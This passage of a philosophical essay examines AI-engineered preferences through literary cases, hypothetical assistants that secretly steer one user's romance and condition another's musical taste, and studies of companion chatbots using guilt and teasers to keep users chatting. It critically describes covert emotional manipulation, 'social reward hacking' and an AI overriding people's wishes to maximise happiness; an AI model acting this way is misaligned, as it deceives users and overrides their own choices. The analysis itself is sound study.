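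How the mother's love began seems less important than whether it now responds to her son. One could object that the pill would work without the reasons, and might make her love a doll just as readily. But a feeling can begin for one reason and continue for another, as when a man first talks to his future wife because he has missed his train. If the mother worries when her son is ill and delights in what makes him different from his sister, her love responds to him. It is harder to say that she loves him in particular if she would feel exactly the same whatever he was like or did.

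Felicitas Kraemer proposes a test that depends less on reasons. In *Authenticity Anyone?* (2011), she separates authentic emotions from natural ones and argues that an emotion is authentic if the person experiences it as her own. A patient may feel like herself for the first time on an antidepressant. Someone else may find his own natural mood alien.

Shakespeare's *A Midsummer Night's Dream* contains a good test case for Kraemer. A fairy puts a love potion on the eyes of Demetrius, who wakes up adoring Helena. He had courted her before leaving her for someone else, and he now compares his return to recovering his "natural taste" after an illness. The play ends with the couple married and the potion still working. By Kraemer's test, his love is authentic. Many people in the audience will be less sure, because the potion might have made him equally certain that he loved anyone else.

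An AI could exploit the same weakness, since a system that can make someone fall in love may also be able to make the love feel like her own. The test is more useful when the emotion doesn't feel like the person's own. The blogger who fell in love with an AI character felt "hijacked", and we should not ignore that, whatever our theory about his reasons.

### A better-matched partner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, imagined another case of induced love in his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009). Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes in a stone cell beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. An AI made her five minutes earlier to be his ideal partner. The AI's designer wanted people to be happy. He gave it 107 precautions and made it unwilling to lie or to tamper with anyone's mind. The AI concluded that men and women can't make one another as happy as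 possible without its altering their minds, so it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has created new partners for both. It expects humanity to be considerably happier within about a week.

The AI says it has altered only bodies and circumstances. It has made Stephen young again and increased his body's capacity for pleasure, supposedly without touching his mind. It has not erased his love for his wife, Helen, or made him love the stranger. But it knows what will probably happen to a man who lives beside an ideal companion and can't reach his wife for decades. It tells him that by the time he sees Helen again, things between them will have changed.

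When an AI can predict how different circumstances will change a person's feelings, it can choose the feelings by choosing the circumstances. A rule against altering minds therefore gives much less protection than its designer hoped. If Stephen's strongest wish is to spend his life with Helen, the AI overrides it as effectively by moving him to Mars as by rewriting his memories.

The rule still does some good by preserving Stephen's ability to object and resist, though it doesn't give him back the life he wanted. He knows what he has lost and can say that he doesn't want what replaced it. Because his mind is unaltered, he could also refuse the new partner, or spend the next thirty years helping to build a ship. By the AI's count, 89.8% of humanity has asked for its death, and it soon shuts down because one of its precautions requires that at 90%. If it had changed people's attachments directly,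 it might have received no complaints at all.

Some readers have defended the outcome because people will be healthier and happier, and several would prefer that world to ours. One argued that love means caring about the other person's happiness. If Stephen really loves Helen, in this reader's view, he should be glad that she will be happier without him, and she should be glad for him. They may be angry and miss each other, but they should accept the result.

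This defence reduces love to wanting the other person to be happy. Stephen wants that for Helen, but he also wants to live with her and keep his promises to her. For her sake, he should also care about what she wants. If Helen would rather be with him than be happier with someone else, a husband who respects her has a reason to object on her behalf. The defence works only if each of them cares about the other's happiness and disregards what the other wants.

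*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) lists irreplaceability among the common features of close relationships, meaning that the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one partner's place. Stephen wanted to be happy with Helen, but the AI treats her as one source of happiness among others and finds him a better one.

One reader's variation has no artificial women and no separate planets. The AI breaks up every couple, moves the partners too far apart to meet, and pairs each of them with a real person who suits them better. This should satisfy anyone who objected only to the new partners being artificial, but Stephen would have the same complaint as before.

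The objection about Helen, however, concerns attachments that already exist, and somebody with no partner would lose much less. A lonely man who had been hoping to meet someone might want what the AI offered, provided it asked him.

### What users want from a chatbot, and whether they like it

Companies do not yet make ideal partners, but hundreds of millions of people have used apps that offer artificial companions. Evidence about these apps is easy to misread because people can want something without liking it, and can want and like it without endorsing the want. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting is the motivation to seek it out or continue it. Endorsing, or reflective endorsement, is approving of a want after considering it and how it arose. For example, someone may check their phone forty times a day, hardly enjoy it, and wish they could stop.

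Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI can change a user's preferences while the system is trying to satisfy them. A user may grow attached to the AI, feel indebted to it or want to please it, and these feelings can affect how she judges its behaviour. They call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences for short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, at the expense of her long-term wellbeing. Their argument is theoretical, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

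*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanging four messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint of something still to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used one. Because the figures come from short conversations with simulated users, they don't measure how often real people receive such replies.

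To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and then choose a farewell message to send. When the chatbot replied with a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When it replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. Even when it pretended to grab the user's arm, they sent 1.59 messages, some of them angry. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they meant to leave.

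In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment remained at about 57. Neither expected enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues thus found that a brief kind of wanting could rise without any more liking, but they did not measure attachment. They had also told everyone to say goodbye, whether or not they were ready to go, so it is uncertain how many people the chatbot kept in the conversation against their wishes.

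Their last experiment came closest to measuring disapproval. They showed 1,137 people a goodbye and one of the replies. People rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Yet hinting at one more thing, the tactic that had kept people longest, did not make them more inclined to stop using the app. A company that relied on customers leaving in protest to identify manipulation would therefore miss its most effective tactic. However, these people were judging a scene they had read, not an app they were attached to themselves.

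### Weeks instead of minutes

Longer trials come closer to Ines's four months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent, which suggests that intimate talk doesn't always create attachment.

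People who used the chatbot more were also lonelier and more dependent, and they spent less time with others. Because participants chose how much to use it, this correlation doesn't show whether loneliness increased their use or their use made them lonelier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI and MIT, lists the scales, which covered loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Dependence is closer to wanting than to liking, and none of these scales measures whether a person approves of her attachment after reflecting on it.

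A smaller worry is that people will stop wanting human company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives some evidence against this. For three weeks, one group spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot and another played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. After one week and after two, the chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect with other people. The chatbot may have encouraged them to be sociable, or it may have left them unsatisfied.

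The most informative trial measured wanting and liking separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each person to one version, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the chatbot's manner.

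People found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation and 4 points by the twentieth. People who talked to the warmer versions also reported more sadness when the conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and this gap widened over the month. They reported feeling less understood as the weeks went by. At the end, they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by almost 6 points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth had no such effect a month later.

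The warmer versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after four weeks the researchers detected no benefit to emotional or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and people reacted less well to the warmest.

Across all the versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warmer versions produced one additional case for every 23 people compared with the colder ones, or about 4 percentage points. Most of these participants would therefore probably have shown the pattern without the added warmth. When warmth was combined with emotional conversations, the estimate rose to one additional case for every 11 people.

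Their main measure of wanting, sadness at the end of conversations, is also debatable. It rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and someone can be sad on the last day of a holiday without craving another. The increased interest in future companionship is better evidence that the chatbot had created a want. But it doesn't show whether people endorsed that want, and neither does any other reported measure.

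Researchers could measure endorsement fairly easily. After the month, they could tell participants that the chatbot had been tuned to seek a relationship, show them how much more attached people had become to the warmer versions, and ask whether they were glad to feel as they did. Some people would probably be untroubled, and others would feel as the blogger did. Without asking this, the trials can show that warmth increases attachment, but not whether people would choose that attachment.

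### Ines and Piet

Ines is not in an experience machine, because Piet exists, what she knows about him is true, and he loves her. If she ever wanted to love and be loved, she has that, whereas the blogger had at most the feeling of it. Her love also has reasons, such as Piet's kindness and the children they both hope to have. If his becoming cruel would weaken her love, then it responds to him and not only to the songs in the car. It presumably also feels like her own.

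What happened to her was less bad than what happened to Stephen, because she had no one like Helen to lose. But he fared better in one way, since the AI told him within minutes what it had done.

Ines now sees Piet as irreplaceable, but for an assistant whose only objective is her lasting contentment, he is just the best match it has found so far. If a better one joins the climbing hall in three years, the assistant will have the same reason to arrange that attachment and let this one fade. It could do so without directly altering her mind, by booking her dinners with Piet on evenings when both of them are exhausted. That would override what she wants by then, even if she ended up happier.

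The chatbot trials concern attachment to a product, so they can't predict how a love affair will go, but they do suggest what to check. In the first four months, Ines saw Piet only when she was rested and cheerful, so enjoying his company then told her little about how much she would like him on an ordinary day. After a year she has presumably seen him on worse days. If the assistant stopped managing her evenings and she still enjoyed living with him, her liking would have survived without its help. If she enjoyed his company less and less but dreaded being apart from him, she would resemble the 23%.

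Nobody, including Ines, can know yet whether she endorses her love. She can approve of Piet, but she can't consider how she came to love him while the assistant keeps that from her. Someone would have to tell her about the bookings and the songs. She might laugh and stay with him. She might stay with him but get rid of the assistant, accepting the love but not the way the AI had treated her. Or she might no longer trust the feeling.

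Piet would need to hear it too. He thinks a woman noticed him at a climbing wall, and he may care a lot whether she would have noticed him on her own.

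## Conditioning a taste

Dov's case involves no one like Piet, because no one else's life depends on whether Dov likes free jazz. There is also nothing wrong with liking it, so if the AI wronged him, the wrong must lie in how he came to like it. In 2023 the researcher Nora Ammann devised three examples, also about jazz, to isolate the question of how a person comes to like something.

### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

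Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music, and he falls asleep. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he enjoys jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, reading books on jazz and going to concerts.

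All three end up loving the same music, yet most people are troubled by what happened to Elsa but not to Daniel. Ammann concludes that the process must make the difference. She calls a change of values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. She proposes that legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the change herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then wore down her ability to leave.

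Ammann admits that Finley's case is unclear. Finley never set out to explore jazz, the recommender serves the company's income more than Finley's education, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But Finley can close the app, which is far more freedom than the cult allows. Ammann regards her criterion as a starting point and wants to test it on the cases of parents and teachers.

The criterion has two parts, directing the change and being able to stop it, and a person can have one without the other. A woman who decides to have a child directs the change in her values but can't call it off once the child is born. A man who picks up his flatmate's love of cricket directs very little of the change, though he could stop watching at any time. Comparing Daniel with Elsa doesn't show which part matters more, because Daniel has both and Elsa has neither.

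### Friends, drugs and a hanging bridge

One of Ammann's readers objected that groups reshape people's values all the time. A newcomer at first only pretends to share the group's values, but others tend to notice insincerity, so it is easier for him to start meaning what he says. The reader thought this was mostly fine. If so, self-direction is too strict a test, because few people who share their friends' taste in music ever decided to.

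The same reader tried out a simpler rule, that a change is illegitimate if something physically intrudes on the brain, as heroin does. This would also rule out antidepressants, which act on the brain and can change what someone values, even though a depressed patient may be very glad of them. Adding an exception for drugs taken voluntarily doesn't resolve cases where the drug has an effect that nobody predicted. The rule would also permit what Dov's assistant did, because it affected his brain only in the way any conversation does.

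The other half of Ammann's criterion works better for social groups. Someone who notices that he has started laughing at jokes he doesn't find funny can see less of the people who tell them. When a group makes this difficult, by cutting members off from old friends or punishing doubt, outsiders start to call it a cult. Children are a harder case. A girl who hears her parents' records at dinner did not choose them and can't leave the table. Most people still think this is harmless, perhaps because she will be able to choose her own music when she is older.

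Another reader pointed out that some good changes can't be stopped midway, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. If someone wants to cross, and would still want to if she knew everything relevant, the crossing seems acceptable even though she can't turn back. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument but doubted that there is a single fully informed version of a person, or that anyone could know what that version would think. She accepted that insisting on legitimacy means losing some good changes, but feared that giving it up would lead to worse results.

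The bridge example is less of a problem for her criterion than it seems. The walker knows that it is a bridge, and she chooses to give up the power to stop while she can still refuse, as a patient does before an anaesthetic. Dov never knew that the AI was conditioning his taste. He could have stopped it by leaving the room, as he used to when anyone put on free jazz, but the AI kept the volume low and the excerpts short so that he would have no reason to leave.

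### Seeking a taste before having it

Daniel can't be listening to jazz out of love for it, because he doesn't love it yet. If he is listening only to please his friend, he has no reason to continue once she is pleased. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a third possibility in *Aspiration* (2018). She argues that people can rationally work towards a value they do not yet have, and she calls this aspiration. Their reasons, which she calls proleptic, rest on a value they grasp only dimly and expect to grasp better later.

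Callard's example is a student in a music appreciation class. The student may get through a long symphony by thinking of her grade, or by promising herself some chocolate at the end. If she wanted only these rewards, she would be content to finish the course with a good grade and no love of music, but an aspiring student would feel that she had failed. For the aspiring student, the grade and the chocolate stand in for a better reason that she can't yet state.

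This account makes a change of taste look less like a blind choice than L. A. Paul's vampire example does. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire has to choose once, without knowing what it will be like, whereas Daniel can notice a bass line in the third week that he missed in the first and adjust his idea of what he is looking for. The account also distinguishes Daniel from Hansel, who had himself conditioned to want to work. Hansel's project was sensible, but it wasn't aspiration, because he already understood everything he hoped to get from it.

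Suspecting that a taste is worth acquiring does not by itself make the change legitimate. Elsa may have joined the cult because she suspected that its members had found something in jazz that she had missed, which would give her a proleptic reason as good as Daniel's. But a fair trial of a taste must leave the person free to decide that it isn't for them. Daniel might have listened for six weeks, found nothing, and gone back to his old records, whereas the cult would have treated Elsa's boredom as a fault to be corrected.

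Dov had no idea. The student's chocolate and Dov's coffee both attach a small pleasure to difficult music. But the student uses the chocolate to keep herself listening for something, while the AI used the coffee so that Dov wouldn't have to try.

### Hume's judges

The AI would have a better defence if Dov now hears something that was always there, since nobody would call it manipulation to cure a man's deafness. David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) discusses whether tastes can be better or worse in this way. Hume grants that beauty is a matter of feeling and not a quality in objects, which seems to imply that all tastes are equally sound. But hardly anyone believes this when two writers differ greatly in quality, and Hume thought that a person who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would be ridiculous.

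Hume's solution is that some people are better judges than others. A good judge has good sense and a delicate perception, has practised judging that kind of work, has compared many examples of it, and is free from prejudice. The shared verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other detects a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

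If Hume is right, training can improve a taste, because practice and comparison let people perceive more of what they are judging. Dov's old opinion of free jazz was worth little because he had never stayed to listen. His new opinion is worth more if he hears differences that other listeners can confirm, such as which of two drummers is playing or where a performance falters. But a good judge must also be free from prejudice, and the AI that gave Dov practice also biased him in the music's favour by linking it to the pleasure of his morning coffee.

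Hume also allows for differences in taste that are nobody's fault. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he isn't wrong at any age. An excellent judge might understand free jazz perfectly and still not care for it. So even if Dov hears more in the music than he did, that doesn't mean he ought to love it.

A common objection is that Hume's standard is circular, because it identifies good works by the approval of good judges and good judges by their admiration for good works. Hume replies that whether someone has practice, delicacy and an open mind is a question of fact. The key in the barrel supports him, because one can find it without an opinion on the wine. A more worrying possibility is that experienced judges agree because they all grew up with the same works.

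### Listening for oneself

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen doubts that people chiefly want correct judgements from art. If they did, they could sensibly ask the best critics what to admire and adopt their answers, as they do with doctors. Yet it would be strange to call a painting beautiful on a critic's word without having seen it. In "Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement" (2020), Nguyen explains this by comparing art with puzzles and games. Someone doing a crossword tries to find the right answers, but she does the crossword in order to work them out herself. Copying them from the back of the book would give her the right answers but defeat that purpose.

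Hume and Nguyen would therefore disagree about a pill that gave its user the taste of Hume's best judges overnight. By Hume's standard, the pill would improve her. For Nguyen, it would deprive her of the months she might have spent learning to appreciate the music, though she could still enjoy exploring it afterwards.

Dov also lost those months of sitting through a record that made no sense and going back to it. But the AI gave him a liking rather than a set of opinions, and he has since done most of what Nguyen values by going to concerts, arguing about recordings and finding words for what he hears. The loss also depends on the person. Some people enjoy being baffled, others want something to listen to while they cook, and many lifelong passions began without effort. Dov would lose much more if the AI kept choosing every record by how much it expected him to enjoy it, because he would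 never again need to work at appreciating something unfamiliar.

### Paintings in a lecture room

Hume and Nguyen both assume that attention to a work can reveal what is in it. Psychologists have a less flattering explanation of how tastes form, called the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like whatever they encounter often.

Cutting (2003) tested whether repeated exposure shapes taste in Impressionist art. He took 66 paintings and drawings linked to the collector Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of the 132 works and found 4,232 in 980 books. Adults shown each pair generally preferred the work that appeared in more books. Viewers in the first study recognised fewer than 3% of the images, so most were not simply choosing works they already knew and liked. Children's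 preferences did not follow the book counts.

This pattern could arise because publishers reproduce the better paintings and adults can tell which these are. Cutting therefore tried to shift the preference. Over a term, he began his lectures on perception by showing a few paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Students could see the rarer painting in each of 51 pairs four times and the more common one once. At the end, 116 students chose the more common painting 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides. The classes took the course in different years, so the comparison was not randomised, but the shift appeared in 41 of the 51 pairs.

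Cutting concludes that exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. Publishers reproduce the paintings people like, and seeing the reproductions leads people to like those paintings more. He does not think his viewers were simply picking the better picture.

If exposure alone creates liking, it should make people like bad paintings too. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested this by showing people landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work one reviewer called a crime against aesthetics. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, people liked the Millais paintings more after exposure and the Kinkades less. This fits Hume's remark that a florid and superficial beauty may please at first but "soon palls upon the taste".

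Meskin says in *Bad Art* only that exposure to bad art "may decrease liking for it". The result calls for caution because two painters differ in many ways besides quality, and overexposure can also make people like good work less. People who listen closely to a piece of music, for example, often like it more over the first few hearings and then less. Meskin and colleagues write in a blog post that they considered another supposedly bad painter but dropped him because they came to like his pictures more. They reasoned that if the pictures were bad, they should have become less likeable. Choosing every bad painter this way would make the result circular. Kinkade is a fairer choice because critics had condemned him long before the experiment.

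The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Cutting paired works by the same artist, usually from about the same time and with the same kind of subject, so the two often differed little in quality. Meskin and colleagues chose painters whom they thought far apart in quality. Exposure may well decide which of two similarly good works people prefer, yet fail to make them like a poor one. It would then create some preferences and, in other cases, reveal quality. Someone who believes that quality shapes taste could even argue that repeated glimpses helped Cutting's students notice the merits of the rarer paintings, though two seconds is little time to do so.

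Both experiments show that seeing a particular painting affects how much people like it. Nanay points out in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that this is not quite the same as taste. Dov likes a whole style, including recordings he had never heard. Nanay knew of no exposure experiments on styles of art, but in a comparable result, seeing several faces makes people like a blend of them that they haven't seen. He suspects that the same happens with films. Many influential critics trained on European cinema of the 1960s and later praised directors who compose their shots in a similar way.

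If Nanay is right about the critics, Hume's judges could agree because of what they all watched when they were young. He thinks this weakens a leading argument for objective quality in art, that nothing else could explain such agreement, but doesn't show that there is no such quality. Dov can't settle the matter by pointing out that experts share his new taste. It would help him more if they could point to something in the music that he could then hear for himself.

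### Music before coffee

The AI exposed Dov to free jazz and also paired the music with pleasures, a method called evaluative conditioning. *Associative Learning of Likes and Dislikes* (De Houwer, Thomas and Baeyens, 2001) reports that it works with many kinds of materials and procedures. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, meaning that pairing shifted liking by about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. Psychologists call that a medium effect. It is enough to make a neutral face somewhat more pleasant, but it is much smaller than the change from leaving the room to buying concert tickets.

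More pairings would not necessarily have closed the gap. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an experiment in which the effect stopped growing after about 20 pairings, which the AI could have reached within two weeks. The later months must have worked in some other way, most likely by giving Dov enough practice to follow the music. The coffee plausibly kept him from leaving until he came to like the music itself.

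The early, unnoticed stage is the least realistic part of the story. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger conditioning in people who were aware of the pairing, and Nanay reports that mere exposure stops working when people pay no attention to what they are exposed to. An AI trying to train Dov's taste might therefore have done better by letting him notice the music. But he could notice that jazz comes before coffee without knowing why, so these findings give the AI no incentive to explain itself.

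Conditioning also differs from exposure in that the liking it produces need not depend on the music itself. Even if one doubts the Kinkade result, repeated looking at least gives viewers a chance to find a painting disappointing. Pairing adds pleasure from another source, so Dov's coffee might have increased his liking for a dull jingle as much as it did for free jazz. His early liking for the music is therefore no evidence that the music itself had anything to offer him.

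In some conditioning experiments, people liked the paired thing less after researchers made the original source of pleasure unpleasant. A similar change could show how much Dov's liking for the music still depends on the pairing. If he gave up coffee, injured his knee and fell out with the friend whose messages used to follow the music, a liking that depended on those pleasures should weaken. If he still wanted to go to the concert on Friday, his liking would no longer depend only on them.

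### What recommenders change

Finley's recommender did something in between. It supplied a lot of jazz, with no reward except whatever Finley found in the videos. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) reports the closest experiment to Finley's case. The participants were 110 young adults from Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about electronic music. Every weekday for four weeks, they received a three-minute mix. One group heard twenty different kinds of electronic music, and the other heard only trance, a fast and repetitive kind.

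Right after the four weeks, participants were slightly more open to listening to electronic music than before. A month later, the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant. Everyone received recommendations, so the study had no control group to show what would have happened without them. At the end, participants reported more appreciation than they remembered having at the beginning, but taking part in a study about music can easily bias such memories.

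People who heard the varied mixes tended to like them less than the trance group liked theirs, but they were more curious. In a typical session, 15 of them opened the playlist to find out what they had heard, compared with 9 in the trance group. Their sense of how varied electronic music is also grew more than the trance group's did. A system designed only to maximize liking would have played everyone trance, while one designed to encourage what Hume called comparison, or what Nguyen calls engagement, would have chosen the varied mixes even though people liked them less.

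*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured what more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers played. For 60 days in 2025, one group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as it came out. The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. People with the newer system played 1.2% more distinct titles, and an index of viewing concentration was 1.2% lower for them. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

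This result counts against the fear that better recommenders must push everyone towards the same few hits, but it doesn't show that anybody's taste broadened. Aridor and colleagues explain it with a model in which each viewer's preferences stay fixed and the system gets better at finding titles that suit them. If they are right, the recommender resembles the AI that gave someone a single sock, since it provided an occasion for a preference that already existed. Finley, too, may always have been someone who would love jazz. We can't tell from viewing figures whether that is so or whether the videos created a new taste.

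A lasting change in what someone watches may reflect a change in the recommender system's model of him, even if his taste stays the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that sent users sleep reminders to discourage late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The paper's explanation is that the campaign revealed a strong demand for the promoted content, which users had never had occasion to show, and that the algorithm learned from this and changed what it offered.

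To find out whether recommenders train taste, researchers would have to assign people different music to listen to and then, months later, let them choose without a recommender. The follow-up by Porcaro and colleagues is a small step in that direction, and it found little that lasted. But its participants heard only an hour of music in total, far less exposure than Finley's weeks or Dov's eight months.

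### Pictures that refuse to be ugly

AI systems now make images and music as well as choosing them, so they can also affect taste through what they can supply. Developers often train image generators with a reward model, a second system that scores pictures by how much people in general would like them. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, investigates what happens when a user wants a picture that people in general would not like.

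The researchers took 300 plain descriptions of scenes and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for qualities that such scoring usually penalises, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. One rewrite asked for a dim street with a barely visible red bus, its faded colours evoking loneliness and anxiety. They then compared the picture each generator made from the rewritten request with the one it made from the plain description. For DanceFlux, a generator with extra training towards general appeal, the picture made from the rewritten request fitted that request no better than the plain description's picture did about 64% of the time.

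Some of the reward models also did badly. Given the unusual request and both pictures, one called HPSv3 picked the better match only 38% of the time. An older system that matches pictures to text, with no training on what people like, was right 96.5% of the time, so the requests were not too hard to understand. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images typically get 10 to 15. A language model did most of the judging in these tests, but its choices agreed well with those of human raters.

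When a user asks for a bleak street and gets a handsome one, the system has overridden the user's stated preference in favor of an average one. Calling this an override doesn't require a theory of what the user secretly wants. Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual requests well and still made attractive pictures when asked, which suggests that developers can get both.

These tests show that some generators narrow the range of pictures people see, but they didn't measure whether people's tastes narrow too. Arielli (2024) argues in *Made by and for humans?* that a system built on average preferences will tend to produce kitsch, which pleases at first and later becomes dull, and that seeing it regularly may make people's tastes more uniform. Cutting's work gives some support to this fear, since people come to prefer what they see often. The Kinkade result gives some reason for hope, because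 viewers may tire of pictures that have nothing more to offer. Nobody has yet tracked the tastes of people who regularly see generated images for long enough to tell which effect is stronger.

Arielli also sees a danger in personal tailoring, since a system that gives users only what already suits them keeps them from encountering anything else. Ammann makes a similar point about an assistant that recommends hobbies based on a fixed list of its user's values, because it may prevent legitimate changes in those values just as a cult causes illegitimate ones.

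### Dov's free jazz

The AI probably overrode little of what Dov wanted. He avoided free jazz because it sounded like a din, and now it doesn't. Unless he also wanted something else, such as to keep other people from trying to shape his tastes, his old preference gave him no reason to keep disliking it. The AI would have overridden more if he had been a folk singer whose friendships and work depended on his ear for quiet songs, and the training had spoiled that ear.

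The process is much harder to defend. Dov did not direct it, and he couldn't change it because he didn't know it was happening. Finley at least knew that an app was choosing the videos. Dov also didn't suspect that he was missing something, so he can't claim that the change fulfilled an aspiration. And the AI wasn't sharing something it loved, as Daniel's friend was. The writer C. S. Lewis thought that difference important in the training of feelings.

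His taste may still be sound. One good sign would be that he finds some free jazz tedious, since a liking that came only from the coffee would extend to anything that sounded similar. Another would be that he can hear a recording for the first time, on a bad day and with nothing pleasant to follow, and say something about it that a musician would recognise as true. If he passes such tests, learning where his love of the music came from gives him no reason to give it up, though he could still be angry with the assistant.

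The assistant could have been more open about trying to get Dov to like free jazz. It could have told him that his friends heard something worthwhile in the music, suggested two records and a concert, and offered to drop the subject whenever he wanted. Dov might still have walked out of the concert at the interval, and the assistant would then have had to accept that free jazz was not for him.

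## Whether it matters that a preference was engineered

Dov chose neither his love of free jazz nor his earlier dislike of it. His old taste presumably came from his hearing, his parents' records and whatever his friends played at school. Nobody chooses the genes, parents or culture that form their preferences, yet people still respect one another's preferences. A sceptic can therefore argue that it makes no difference whether a preference was engineered. On this view, an installed preference, meaning one that somebody else deliberately produced, belongs to the person who has it as much as any other preference does.

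The sceptic is right that outside influence alone can't disqualify a preference. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that if culture, family and friends had not shaped our values, we might not have any. A critic of Dov's assistant still has to explain how its influence differs from a parent's. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, defends an argument that makes this look very hard.

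### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom's own subject is blame. He asks whether people deserve it if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum meets the conditions that philosophers usually set for responsibility. He approves of the desire that moves him, and it is not irresistible. He would have spared White if his reasons had been different enough, and he sometimes lets moral considerations restrain him. The cases differ in how he came to reason as he does:

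- **Button:** Just before Plum thinks about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know this will lead him to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
- **Programming:** Neuroscientists create Plum and programme him to reason selfishly much of the time, which eventually leads to the killing.
- **Training:** Plum's family and community train him to reason this way when he is too young to resist.
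- **Ordinary life:** Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world and turns out just as selfish.

The argument's premises are that Plum is not responsible in the button case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case and that, if determinism is true, nobody else is responsible for anything either.

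The premise about the button relies on readers' reactions, so Pereboom tries to remove anything that might distort them. For instance, readers may assume that the neuroscientists would have used more force if Plum had hesitated, and ordinary causes don't adjust like that. Pereboom therefore supposes that their equipment can add exactly 15 units of selfishness, just enough to make Plum kill White. If Plum had heard that morning of an unexpectedly large pay rise, he would have needed 16 units, and White would have lived. Plum still responds to his circumstances, much as people do when bad news or a disgusting smell affects how they behave.

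Pereboom defends the other premise by comparing each case with the next. Programming works with a longer delay than the button, and training is a less strange cause than programming. In the ordinary case, determinism covers everything that happens, not only Plum's upbringing. Pereboom thinks none of these differences could make Plum responsible, because in every case causes beyond his control determine his decision.

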